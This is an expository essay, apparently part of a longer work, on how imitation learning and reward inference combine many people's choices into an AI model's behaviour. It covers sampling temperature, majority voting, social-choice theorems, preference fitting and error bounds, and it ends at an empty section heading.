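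Real errors are rarely independent, because people share evidence, concepts and circumstances, as when a misleading witness misleads the whole jury. The revised theorem favored in the encyclopedia entry therefore allows for both easy cases, where each juror is more likely right than wrong, and misleading cases, where each is more likely to be wrong. As the jury grows, it gets nearly all the easy cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its overall reliability approaches the share of easy cases plus half the share of cases where each juror has an even chance of being right.

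A majority vote can make conduct worse in situations where most people give in to temptation. Suppose everyone in a pool is honest 90% of the time in ordinary situations but only 30% of the time when declaring cash income to the tax office. If tax questions make up a tenth of a test, each person scores 84%. At a temperature near 0, the model is always honest in ordinary situations and never honest about tax, so it scores 90%. It is more honest on this test than any of its demonstrators, but a developer who looked only at the average might not notice that it lies about tax every time.

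### The same vote can remove good behaviour

The temperature formula does not favour good acts over bad ones. Three people might supply equal shares of the examples, each honest on two subjects out of three.

| | Money | Health | Family | Honest on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | lies | honest | honest | 2 of 3 |
| Emil | honest | lies | honest | 2 of 3 |
| Fay | honest | honest | lies | 2 of 3 |
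| Majority | honest | honest | honest | 3 of 3 |

At temperature 1, the model is honest two thirds of the time, as is each demonstrator. Near temperature 0, it is always honest, because it chooses the most common response, and on every subject two demonstrators are honest and one lies.

If we swap "honest" and "lies" throughout, each person is honest on only one subject. On each subject, two people lie, so a model that follows the majority never tells the truth and scores 0%, although each demonstrator scores 33%. In both versions, the model stays within the choice range on every subject, since someone always lies and someone is always honest. But its average is higher than every demonstrator's in the first version and lower in the second.

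Whether a low temperature improves a model's conduct therefore depends on how often people behave well in each kind of situation. On any subject where most of the examples are bad, a low temperature makes the model worse than the pool, even if the people in the pool are decent on the whole.

### Whether differences in values are errors

The jury theorem assumes that there is a right answer. There is one when people choose a chess move or guess the weight of an ox, but it is less clear what would count as an error in someone's values.

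Much bad conduct looks like error. A man who lies to his sister to get out of a dinner may agree that he shouldn't have, and on a better day he would have told her the truth. If people mostly share a standard and fall short of it at different times and for unrelated reasons, their lapses resemble the chess players' scattered mistakes, and a vote removes them. This argument doesn't need moral facts that exist independently of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on a constructivist view, where moral facts depend on what a society has accepted, a shared standard could serve as the right answer, as long as the society settled on it before the vote. If doctors already accept that they should tell patients the truth, a doctor who lies makes a mistake by her own standard.

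In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) object to treating morality this way. They criticise Delphi, a model trained on crowd workers' moral judgements. They recall a contest, described by Francis Galton in 1907, in which the average of many guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. Scales can settle what an ox weighs, and Talat and colleagues think it is a category error to treat moral questions as if they had the same kind of answer. The average judgement often reflects the majority or the status quo, and their example is the prejudice against Roma people that most of the population holds in some parts of Europe. They also argue that moral change depends on dissent, as in the abolition of slavery.

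Sampling at a low temperature suppresses minority views. Suppose a tenth of the writers in a slaveholding society condemned slavery, and a model learned from everything the society wrote on the subject. The model would condemn slavery in a tenth of its answers at temperature 1, but almost never at temperatures near 0.

The objection by Talat and colleagues is convincing against the claim that the most common view is the correct one, but it has less force against the narrower claim that a vote can remove conduct that even the people responsible consider wrong. An exact imitator can't distinguish such lapses from minority views using single answers. For example, ten people who each break one promise in ten produce the same mixture as a group in which nine people always keep their promises and the tenth, who thinks promises don't bind anyone, never does. In both pools 90% of the examples show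 a kept promise, and near temperature 0 the model keeps every promise. The vote removes lapses that nobody defends in the first case, but a person's considered view in the second. Distinguishing the two cases would require records of each person's conduct on several occasions, which most pools lack.

Some disagreements are clearly not lapses. The Moral Machine was an online study that asked people whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people to build a procedure for settling such cases. The procedure estimates how much weight each person gives to features of an outcome, such as who would die, and then averages the weights over everyone. To study how minorities fare under this procedure, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, took a simplified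 population of two groups, each of whose members all agreed, and counted how often the smaller group got its way when the groups disagreed.

Averaging weights differs from imitation, but the comparison is useful. The table gives results from Feffer and colleagues' formulas and from the temperature formula for a minority of 30%. In the temperature rows, each figure is the share of the model's answers that follow the minority.

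| Procedure | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1, or following one person drawn at random | 30% |
| Averaging weights, groups disagree on half of all cases | 26% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 16% |
| Averaging weights, groups disagree on five sixths of all cases | 13% |
| Temperature near 0, or taking the median of each weight | 0% |

Averaging gives the minority less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. The analysis also covers people who exaggerate their views to influence the average. Whenever this exaggeration settles into a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute.

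Only the random draw is proportional, but Feffer and colleagues repeat the old complaints that it leaves too much to chance and is a poor way to make momentous decisions. A car that spared pedestrians in 70% of identical emergencies and passengers in the other 30% would in one sense be fair to both camps, but few people would want to drive it or walk near it. Feffer and colleagues instead suggest giving people ways to debate and reconcile their values, since no voting procedure can replace that process.

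The case for treating differences as noise is therefore strong for ordinary lying and cruelty, where most people accept a standard and many fall short of it. It is weak for questions such as euthanasia, on which people still disagree after careful thought. A developer who sets one temperature for the whole model treats both kinds of difference the same way.

### A majority can hold views that nobody holds

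Voting on each question separately can also produce answers that contradict each other. Ana accepts that a lie would prevent serious harm (P), that preventing serious harm justifies lying (Q) and that the lie is right (R), while Ben accepts only P and Chi only Q. In separate conversations at temperature 1, the model accepted both premises and rejected the conclusion in 8 cases out of 27. At temperature 0.5, each majority answer has a probability of 80%, so the model gives this combination 51% of the time. Near 0 it always does, although all three people are consistent. Lowering the temperature removed the scattered lapses in honesty, but here it makes the model contradict itself more often.

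Legal scholars found this pattern in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three judges who must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant's behaviour breached it, and so whether the defendant is liable. Two of the three can find that there was a contract, two can find that there was a breach, and two can still find that the defendant isn't liable. List and Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma. A group can either follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or stay consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

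They then prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns any procedure that turns the judgements of two or more people into one collective set, where the questions include at least P, Q, "P and Q" and its negation. They ask for three things:

- **Universal domain.** The procedure works for every possible combination of people's views, provided that each person's own views are rational.
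- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which views.
- **Systematicity.** The collective answer to a question depends only on people's answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

They also want the collective views to be rational, meaning complete (they include each proposition or its negation), consistent (they never include both) and deductively closed (they include whatever follows from them). No procedure meets all of these demands. An exact imitator with equal weights, run near temperature 0 in a fresh conversation for each question, satisfies the three conditions except when there are ties. Its answers will therefore be irrational for some pools, including that of Ana, Ben and Chi.

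List and Pettit discuss several ways out, and each has a counterpart in how people build or use models.

The first is to hope for a pool in which the problem can't arise. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting avoids the problem if the people can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of people, the majority's answers are then exactly those of the person in the middle. A model trained on such a pool, with equal weights, would hold the views of a real demonstrator, even near temperature 0. Ana, Ben and Chi can't form such a line, because each is alone on one question and so would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. The condition may nearly hold when a single political divide explains most of people's answers.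 It is less likely to hold when questions of fact and questions of principle divide people differently.

The second way out is to give up anonymity and let one person decide. A developer could do this by training the model on one careful author's answers. The model would then be as consistent as that author, but it would no longer represent the pool.

Another option is to give up systematicity and treat some questions as prior to others. The group votes on P and Q and works out R from the result. For Ana, Ben and Chi, this gives yes to P, Q and R, which is Ana's view, although Ben and Chi think the lie is wrong. List and Pettit give a starker example. Three workers must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose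 the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each claim, so a group that reasoned from its majority views would make the sacrifice.

An exact imitator asked directly about the sacrifice would always refuse, because no demonstrator accepts it. But a model that took the majority view on each premise and then reasoned correctly to the conclusion would accept the sacrifice. Making a model's views more coherent can therefore push it outside the choice range that imitation guarantees.

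The remaining practical option is to leave some questions open. If there are $k$ questions and the group endorses a view only when more than $(k-1)/k$ of its members support it, the endorsed views can't contradict one another. With three questions, more than two thirds must agree, so Ana, Ben and Chi would endorse nothing. With a hundred questions, more than 99% must agree. A model could follow this rule by taking a position only when its learned probability is above the threshold and otherwise reporting that people disagree, but on a long list of moral questions it would rarely take one.

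A lottery also avoids the contradiction, and it falls outside the theorem, which covers only procedures with a fixed result for each combination of views. A model at temperature 1 that answers all three questions in one conversation works like a lottery, because its first answers narrow down whose views it is expressing. At a temperature near 0, the model is still consistent within a single conversation, but the order of the questions starts to matter, because the first question determines which demonstrator's views are ruled out. If someone asks about P first, the model answers yes, which rules out Chi. Ana and Ben are then equally likely, and the model's answers end up matching the views of one of them. If someone asks about R first, the model answers no, which rules out Ana, and its answers end up matching Ben's views or Chi's.

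### Votes split by wording

The discussion so far has treated each view as a single action. But language models produce words, so a view that people express in many ways can lose to a less popular view that they always express in the same way.

Suppose 60% of the examples oppose a practice, in six equally common phrasings that begin with six different words, and 40% support it in one fixed phrase. Each opposing phrasing makes up 10% of the examples, so the most common first word is the one that begins the supporting phrase. At temperature 1 the model supports the practice 40% of the time, as its demonstrators do. At 0.5 it supports it 73% of the time, and near 0 it always does. Below a temperature of about 0.77, the model expresses the minority view more often than the majority view.

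The outcome depends on where the phrasings first differ, because the program applies the temperature to one token at a time. If all six opposing phrasings begin with "No" and the supporting phrase begins with "Yes", then "No" has 60% of the examples for the first word and the majority view wins. The same model at the same temperature could therefore give one view on a survey that requires a one-word answer and the opposite view to a user who asks for advice in plain English. Slogans have an advantage when the user asks for advice, because the people who repeat a slogan all use the same words.

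One remedy is to sample several complete answers and group those that mean the same before counting. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) does this for tasks with checkable answers. For example, it groups computer programs that behave identically on a set of test inputs. It also merges word-for-word copies and counts each distinct text as one vote, which makes sense for long solutions because they rarely repeat by chance. With short moral answers, that rule would overcorrect. If 90% of people expressed one view in the same set phrase and 10% expressed another in six different phrasings, the majority view would get a single vote and lose once the sample included at least two of the six.

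Moral answers also can't be run on test inputs to check which are equivalent. "You shouldn't lie to her" and "I wouldn't lie to her" might express the same view or two different ones, and whoever writes the grouping rule has to decide. In a close vote, that decision can determine which view the model gives.

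## Inferring one set of values from many people's choices

Unlike imitation, reward inference estimates a goal, expressed as a numerical score for each outcome, that would explain people's choices. One advantage is that goals carry over to new situations better than habits do. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) point out in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* that a slight change in a robot's surroundings can make imitation fail, while the demonstrator's goal may still apply.

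The standard method assumes that people choose noisily. If a person gives options A and B the scores $u(A)$ and $u(B)$, she picks A with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}}.$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two options' scores determines how often a person picks the higher-scoring one. She picks each option 50% of the time if their scores are equal, and the higher-scoring one 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% if it is 3. To infer the scores, a program searches for the ones that make the recorded choices most probable.

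Suppose that when a friend has written a bad novel, 60% of equally weighted demonstrators always give a blunt verdict and 40% always flatter. The best-fitting gap in value between the two responses is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 in favour of bluntness. That gap describes one nearly indifferent person who flatters two times out of five, but nobody in the pool behaves that way. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary person a "mythical user".

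If the model acted according to the Bradley–Terry formula, it would be blunt 60% of the time, just like an exact imitator. But developers usually train a model to get the highest score it can, and a model that fully maximizes this score is always blunt, even if the split is only 51 to 49. In practice, developers also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, so the result is somewhere in between. If the model starts as an exact imitator and the penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) has the same weight as the score, it ends up blunt 69% of the time.

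### Values and mistakes fit the same choices

People don't always act on their values, so a more general version of the formula multiplies the score gap by a number $\beta$, which measures how reliably a person's choices follow her scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(A) - u(B))}}.$$

Only the product of $\beta$ and the gap affects the choices. A person who is blunt 60% of the time might have a gap of 0.41 and a $\beta$ of 1. Or she might have a gap of 4.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, in which case she cares ten times as much about bluntness but is ten times worse at acting on it. Or the gap might be −0.41 and $\beta$ −1, in which case she wants to flatter and tends to do the opposite. Observing more choices of the same kind can't show which explanation is correct.

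Armstrong and Mindermann argued in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that any behaviour can come from many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. For example, the same behaviour could be a perfectly rational pursuit of one goal or a perfectly self-defeating pursuit of its opposite. Choosing the simplest combination doesn't reliably identify the right one, because absurd combinations can be about as simple as the sensible one. A researcher therefore has to assume something about the mistakes people make in order to infer their values from their choices.

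Robotics researchers face this problem in practice. *Imitating the Imperfect* describes a method that sorts recorded acts into good and bad groups by using the fact that some demonstrators act well more often than others. Even when the demonstrators acted well only 5% to 15% of the time, it performed about as well as methods trained on the good acts alone. But the sorting doesn't show which group is the good one, so an expert has to label at least one example. In *Learning to Discern*, Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) call estimating people's skill without any outside label "inherently ill-posed", and they train their own method on demonstrations already graded for quality.

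If the two groups of acts were "tells kind lies" and "never lies", whoever supplied the label would decide for everyone in the pool whether kind lies are acceptable.

### How strongly people care

A person's choices show which option they prefer, but often not by how much. Of the two people who disagree about a colleague's mistake, one prefers a public correction, then a private word, then silence, and the other ranks them in reverse. If they supply equal numbers of comparisons, every pair of options splits 50–50 and all three options get the same fitted score.

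Both people valued the private word at 0.8, well above the 0.5 they get on average from a coin toss between the extremes. If they valued it at only 0.2, the coin toss would be better. Their rankings are the same in both cases, so a developer who had only the comparisons couldn't tell whether the private word was better than the coin toss. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that even unlimited pooled comparisons aren't always enough to rank options by their average value to people.

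They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of customers lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, showing it benefits customers by 1.2 units on average. But the fitted score is higher for leaving it out, by $\log 4$ (about 1.4), because that option wins four out of five comparisons.

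Inconsistency in a person's choices can sometimes reveal how much she cares. If she faces the same choice many times and follows the Bradley–Terry model, how often she picks each option shows how far apart she scores them. This doesn't work for a pool with one anonymous choice per person. Even with a long record for each person, comparing these gaps between people requires assuming that their choices are equally noisy. For example, someone who orders tea every morning may have a firm habit and hardly mind getting coffee.

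### What Harsanyi's theorem requires

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining people's preferences. It concerns preferences over gambles, such as a 50% chance of a public correction and a 50% chance of silence. Suppose each person's preferences over gambles are consistent enough to amount to maximizing an expected score, and the combined preferences are too. Suppose also that whenever everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the combined preferences are indifferent as well. Then the combined score must be a weighted sum of the individual scores, apart from a constant:

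$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x) + c.$$

If the combined preferences must also favour whatever everyone favours, the weights never need to be negative.

With equal weights, a model that maximized $U$ would always have the private word with the colleague. Neither person ever demonstrated that behaviour, so it is outside the choice range. Serving what people value can therefore require different behaviour from staying within the range of what they do.

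The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and people's choices alone can't determine them. Multiplying one person's scores by ten changes none of her choices, but it gives her ten times the influence on the sum unless someone reduces her weight to match. A developer would also need to know how people choose between gambles, which most pools don't include. The theorem in this form also assumes that people agree on how likely each outcome is. Ana and Chi disagree about whether a lie would prevent serious harm, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

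### More than two options

Adding a third option makes the fitted scores harder to predict. Suppose people could also give the novelist an honest but gentle verdict.

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | blunt | tactful | flattering |
| 40% | tactful | flattering | blunt |

The blunt verdict wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so it averages 60%. The tactful verdict wins 40% against the blunt one and 100% against the flattering one, an average of 70%. The flattering verdict averages 20%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank options by these averages, a voting rule called the Borda count, provided that people compare every pair equally often and the program can give each option any score. A model that maximizes the score is therefore always tactful, although 60% of people prefer bluntness to either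 alternative. A model that exactly imitated people's first choices would be blunt 60% of the time and tactful the rest.

Including flattery in the comparisons changes the result, even though it is nobody's first choice. If the developer had left it out, bluntness would have beaten tact by 60 to 40. One condition in the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) applies to AI, is that the collective preference between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count violates this condition, so a developer who uses it can change the model's values by changing which answers people compare.

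Tact looks like a sensible compromise here, but the fitted scores can also pick an option that is much worse for people on average. Gölz and colleagues measure the worst case. They give each person a value between 0 and 1 for every option and assume that people choose noisily, with the same $\beta$ for everyone. A method's distortion is the highest possible ratio between the best achievable average value and the average value the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. Their central quantity is

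$$D = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 when $\beta$ is 5 and about 5 when $\beta$ is 10.

| Method | Distortion if the model may behave in any way | Distortion if it must stay near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person and many options | at least $D$ | at least $D$ |
| Nash learning | $D$ | $D$ |
| Maximizing one fitted score | more than $D$, at most $D^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without limit for some ways of choosing the pairs |

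Nash learning is meant to find a way of behaving that no permitted alternative would beat in head-to-head comparisons. In the case of the bad novel, that would be bluntness.

No method can do better than $D$ because in some pools people's choices give no information about which option is best. Suppose $\beta$ is 5, and about 9% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The other 91% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.04. The small group chooses the special answer over any other 99% of the time, and the large group chooses the other answer about 55% of the time, so every comparison in the pool splits 50–50. The special answer is worth 0.092 on average and each of the others 0.036, but the data can't identify which answer is the special one.

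These are worst cases, and an ordinary pool may do much better. The measure also assumes that one person's 0.5 is worth as much as another's, which sets the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves unspecified.

### When everyone agrees

If every demonstrator always picks one option over another, so does an exact imitator. An inferred score also preserves this agreement under the conditions that produce the Borda count. If everyone ranks D above C, then anyone who ranks C above some third option also ranks D above it, so D has the higher average and the higher score.

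Real programs must also score answers that nobody has compared, so they calculate each score from the answer's features instead of setting it independently. This can reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two features, bluntness and accuracy, and people compare four answers.

| Answer | Bluntness | Accuracy | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.32 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
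| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

Three quarters of the people like both features but give accuracy ten times the weight of bluntness. The rest care only about avoiding bluntness. The first group prefers D to C because D is more accurate, and the second because D is less blunt. The best fit to all their comparisons gives weights of about 0.42 to bluntness and 0.47 to accuracy, which rank C above D.

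The people disagree about the other five pairs, and those pairs involve much larger differences in the features, so fitting them largely determines both weights. Everyone agrees on how to rank C and D, but the two are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely increases the penalty.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that the standard method and a wide family of similar ones can fail in this way when the score is a weighted sum of features. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report a mistake in the proof but say that correcting it doesn't change the result. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that unanimity can still fail with more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural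 networks with one hidden layer. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the networks behind language models.

One remedy, from Ge and colleagues, is a voting procedure that always respects unanimity, provided that each person's own ranking fits some weighted sum of the features. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the standard training and change the data. In their idealised setting, unanimity holds for weighted sums if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers equally and all the differences are the same size. Nasipuri and colleagues let each answer's score depart from the weighted sum, and look for weights that need few such corrections and contradict few agreed preferences. On a dataset of real people's preferences, their weights contradicted 16% fewer unanimous or majority preferences than the standard fit.

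Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimity becomes rarer as the number of people grows, so among millions of demonstrators there may be few unanimous preferences to violate. They think the problem is more serious when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. A model could then prefer an answer that is worse by every principle its developers gave it.

### Demonstrators who exaggerate

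People who know how a program will use their choices may have a reason to misrepresent them. In the novel example, the 60% who prefer bluntness end up with tact. If they all claimed to prefer flattery to tact, the average for tact would fall from 70% to 40%, flattery would rise to 50%, and bluntness would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive is a well-known property of the Borda count. An exact imitator, which works like a random dictatorship, gives people no comparable reason to hide their favourite.

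Demonstrations differ from survey answers because the demonstrator has to carry them out. Suppose two nurses show a scheduling system how long a home visit should last, and the system adopts the average. One thinks 30 minutes is right and the other thinks 20, so honest demonstrations give an average of 25. The first nurse can raise the average to 30 by demonstrating 40-minute visits, but her own patients then wait longer during the demonstrations.

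Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). In their model, several people first act on their own behalf, and a robot then tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs. People are less tempted to mislead the robot because acting against their own interests lowers their own payoffs. This loss probably deters people less when the demonstrations are brief and the system will run for years. For example, a nurse might accept a week of delays during the demonstrations in order to set the length of every later visit.

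### A separate score for each person

Since one score can't represent people who disagree, some methods infer several. Chen and colleagues assume that each demonstrator's score has a shared part and a personal part:

$$R_i = R_0 + \alpha_i \tilde R_i.$$

Here $R_0$ is the goal of the task, $\tilde R_i$ is a preference for a particular strategy, and $\alpha_i$ is how much that preference counts. In table tennis, for example, everyone wants to return the ball, but players favour different strokes. Training pulls each person's total score towards the shared part, so that the shared part captures as much as possible of what they have in common. In two simulated tasks, the inferred goal closely matched the true one, and the method also worked on a real table-tennis robot.

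The method requires demonstrations labeled by strategy, and it assumes that everyone puts the task ahead of their personal style. This assumption is reasonable for table tennis, but in a moral disagreement people may dispute the goal itself. The method would also treat a prejudice shared by all the demonstrators as part of the goal. The method in *Imitating the Imperfect* makes the stronger assumption that people differ only in how often they act well, so it can't represent two skilled people who want different things.

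Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that works without information about who made each choice. It gives every answer a range of possible scores, which is wide where people seem to disagree. They tested it on comparisons, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without labelling which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard fitted score was higher for the harmful answer 25% of the time. Using a score near the bottom of each answer's range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%. This approach gives the most influence to whichever standard an answer does worst on. That makes sense for dangerous instructions, but on a contested moral question it could let a small group veto an answer that most people want.

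People's separate scores still have to be combined before a single model can act on them. Suppose the best fit gives a woman a gap of 3 in favour of bluntness and a man a gap of 1 in favour of flattery. Adding the two favours bluntness. But the gaps measure only how often she is blunt (95% of the time) and how often he flatters (73%). If he is less consistent than she is, he may care more about sparing the novelist's feelings than she does about being blunt, and the sum would then favour the wrong person.

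## What bounds survive learning errors and further optimization

An exact imitator never does something that no demonstrator would do in the same situation. Real models learn from a limited number of examples and make mistakes, and developers usually train them further to get higher scores. Either the mistakes or the further training can loosen the bound on the probability of a rare, terrible act by many orders of magnitude, and how far it loosens depends on the method.

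### How errors build up over a sequence of acts

Suppose a model learns to drive by copying people, and once in every 1,000 steps it does something they wouldn't have done. That error rate applies to the situations that came up while people were driving. One mistake can take the car onto the verge, where none of them ever drove, and in the worst case the model makes a mistake at every step from then on.

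If the error rate is $\varepsilon$ and the trip has $T$ steps, a first mistake at step $t$ spoils at most $T-t+1$ steps. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

For a trip of 100 steps this is about 5, compared with 0.1 if each mistake spoiled only its own step. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound of this kind, which grows with the square of $T$. Their remedy was to start training with the expert in control and gradually hand over to the learner, so that the expert also demonstrates what to do in situations the learner's mistakes create.

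Something similar can happen in a conversation when the model lies by mistake. The lie increases the weight on habitual liars among the demonstrators, just as a telltale abbreviation increased the weight on nurses, so the model becomes more likely to lie again.

The cost doesn't always grow so fast. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed the ordinary imitation penalty by comparing whole sequences of acts instead of single steps. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the demonstrator produces the whole sequence $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the model does. The squared Hellinger distance between them is

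$$D^2 = \sum_x \Big(\sqrt{P(x)} - \sqrt{Q(x)}\Big)^2,$$

which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they never produce the same sequence. If training chooses among $N$ candidate models, one of which is exactly right, then after $n$ recorded sequences

$$D^2 \le \frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The length of the sequences doesn't appear in this bound. It could still enter through $N$, but $N$ needn't grow with length when the model uses the same network at every step, as language models do.

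For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that the model's total score falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $4R\,D^2$, where $R$ is the highest possible total. If each act scores between 0 and 1, the total shortfall grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$, so the shortfall per act doesn't grow. They also trained models to imitate a simulated walker and an Atari player. With rewards scaled to remove the effect of length, longer runs didn't make the imitators worse.

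A pool of people who disagree doesn't fit that description, even if each member is perfectly predictable, because different members act differently in the same situation. For variable demonstrators, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded conversations. Leaving aside constants and the logarithm, getting the average score per act within 1% could take 10,000 conversations, compared with 100 for a predictable demonstrator. Foster and colleagues show that no learning method can avoid this slower rate in general, although fewer conversations are needed when the demonstrator's varying choices make little difference to the total score.

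The same distance also limits rare events. If some disaster happens in a fraction $p$ of the demonstrators' conversations and a fraction $\hat p$ of the model's, then $(\sqrt{\hat p} - \sqrt{p})^2 \le D^2$, because sorting sequences into disasters and non-disasters can't increase the distance. When $p$ is zero, this gives

$$\hat p \le \frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

An exact imitator would never cause the disaster. For a model trained on a million conversations, with $\ln(N/\delta)$ equal to 1,000, the bound guarantees only that the probability of the disaster is at most 1 in 500. The true probability may well be far lower, but a million conversations without a disaster aren't enough to prove that.

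These results assume realizability, which means that one of the candidate models matches the demonstrators exactly. This is a strong assumption for pooled demonstrators. Ana, Ben and Chi each hold consistent views, but a model that receives only the latest question can't represent all three, however many examples it is trained on, because its next answer can't depend on earlier answers.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, constructed cases in which every candidate model is somewhat wrong. The best candidate has a squared distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the truth, but next-token training picks one whose squared distance is proportional to $\varepsilon^2 T$, where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens. If the best candidate's squared distance is 0.0001 and the text is 1,000 tokens long, the trained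 model's could be about 0.1. The data contain enough information to avoid this growth, but it can occur with any method that adds up a separate penalty for each token. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can eliminate it even for a simple family of models.

### An imitator that asks for help

Most of this theory also assumes that the learner can start again after each attempt. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, consider a learner that can never restart, such as a program that imitates a sales representative writing to clients, since nobody can restart a relationship with a client. Their learner acts only when its leading hypotheses about the demonstrator agree, and otherwise lets the demonstrator choose.

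Suppose the demonstrator is a doctor whose patients ask for a prognosis, and the program is considering three hypotheses about her.

| | Weight | Tells the truth | Stays vague | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.90 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.09 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Lowest of hypotheses 1 and 2 | | 60% | 20% | 0% |

Each hypothesis's weight is its posterior probability, computed from its prior by Bayesian updating. The program ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it keeps hypothesis 2, because 0.09 is more than $0.05 \times 0.99$, and drops hypothesis 3, because 0.01 is less than $0.05 \times 1$.

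For each act, the program then takes the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it. These minimums add up to 80%, so in the other 20% of cases the program asks the doctor and does what she chooses. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average all three hypotheses by weight and lie 1.9% of the time. The program never lies unless the doctor chooses to, because hypothesis 1 gives lying a probability of zero.

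If hypothesis 1 is true, the doctor makes her usual choices in the 20% of cases that come back to her, so she and the program together tell the truth 76% of the time and stay vague 24% of the time, up from 20% for the doctor alone. More generally, as long as the true hypothesis is among those kept, no act becomes more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be for the demonstrator alone, where $\theta$ is the probability of a query. This is because the program takes each act with at most the demonstrator's own probability, and the query adds $\theta$ times that probability.

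Theorem 2 in the paper concerns whether the true hypothesis stays among those kept. If its prior weight is $w$, the chance that it ever drops out is at most $\alpha/w$. Theorem 1 limits the queries. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of a query at step $t$ and there are $A$ possible acts, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le s, \qquad s = \frac{A}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big).$$

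Because the sum is finite, queries must become rarer but need not stop. If $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would add up to about 2.6 over infinitely many steps, yet the program would still make about 2,000 queries in its first million steps.

Choosing $\alpha$ means trading one theorem's guarantee against the other's. Making $\alpha$ ten times smaller makes the truth ten times less likely to drop out, but raises the limit on queries a thousandfold. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend a value a few orders of magnitude below $w$, but they have no general method for estimating $w$, which the developer doesn't know.

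In practice the program may need far fewer queries than the theorem allows. The paper simulates a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million hypotheses and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the program queried the agent about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. If all the hypotheses started with equal weight, the theorem's limit was about $10^{50}$ queries. But the agent's behaviour followed one of the hypotheses exactly, which made the agent much easier to imitate than a person.

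### How weak the guarantee on rare events is

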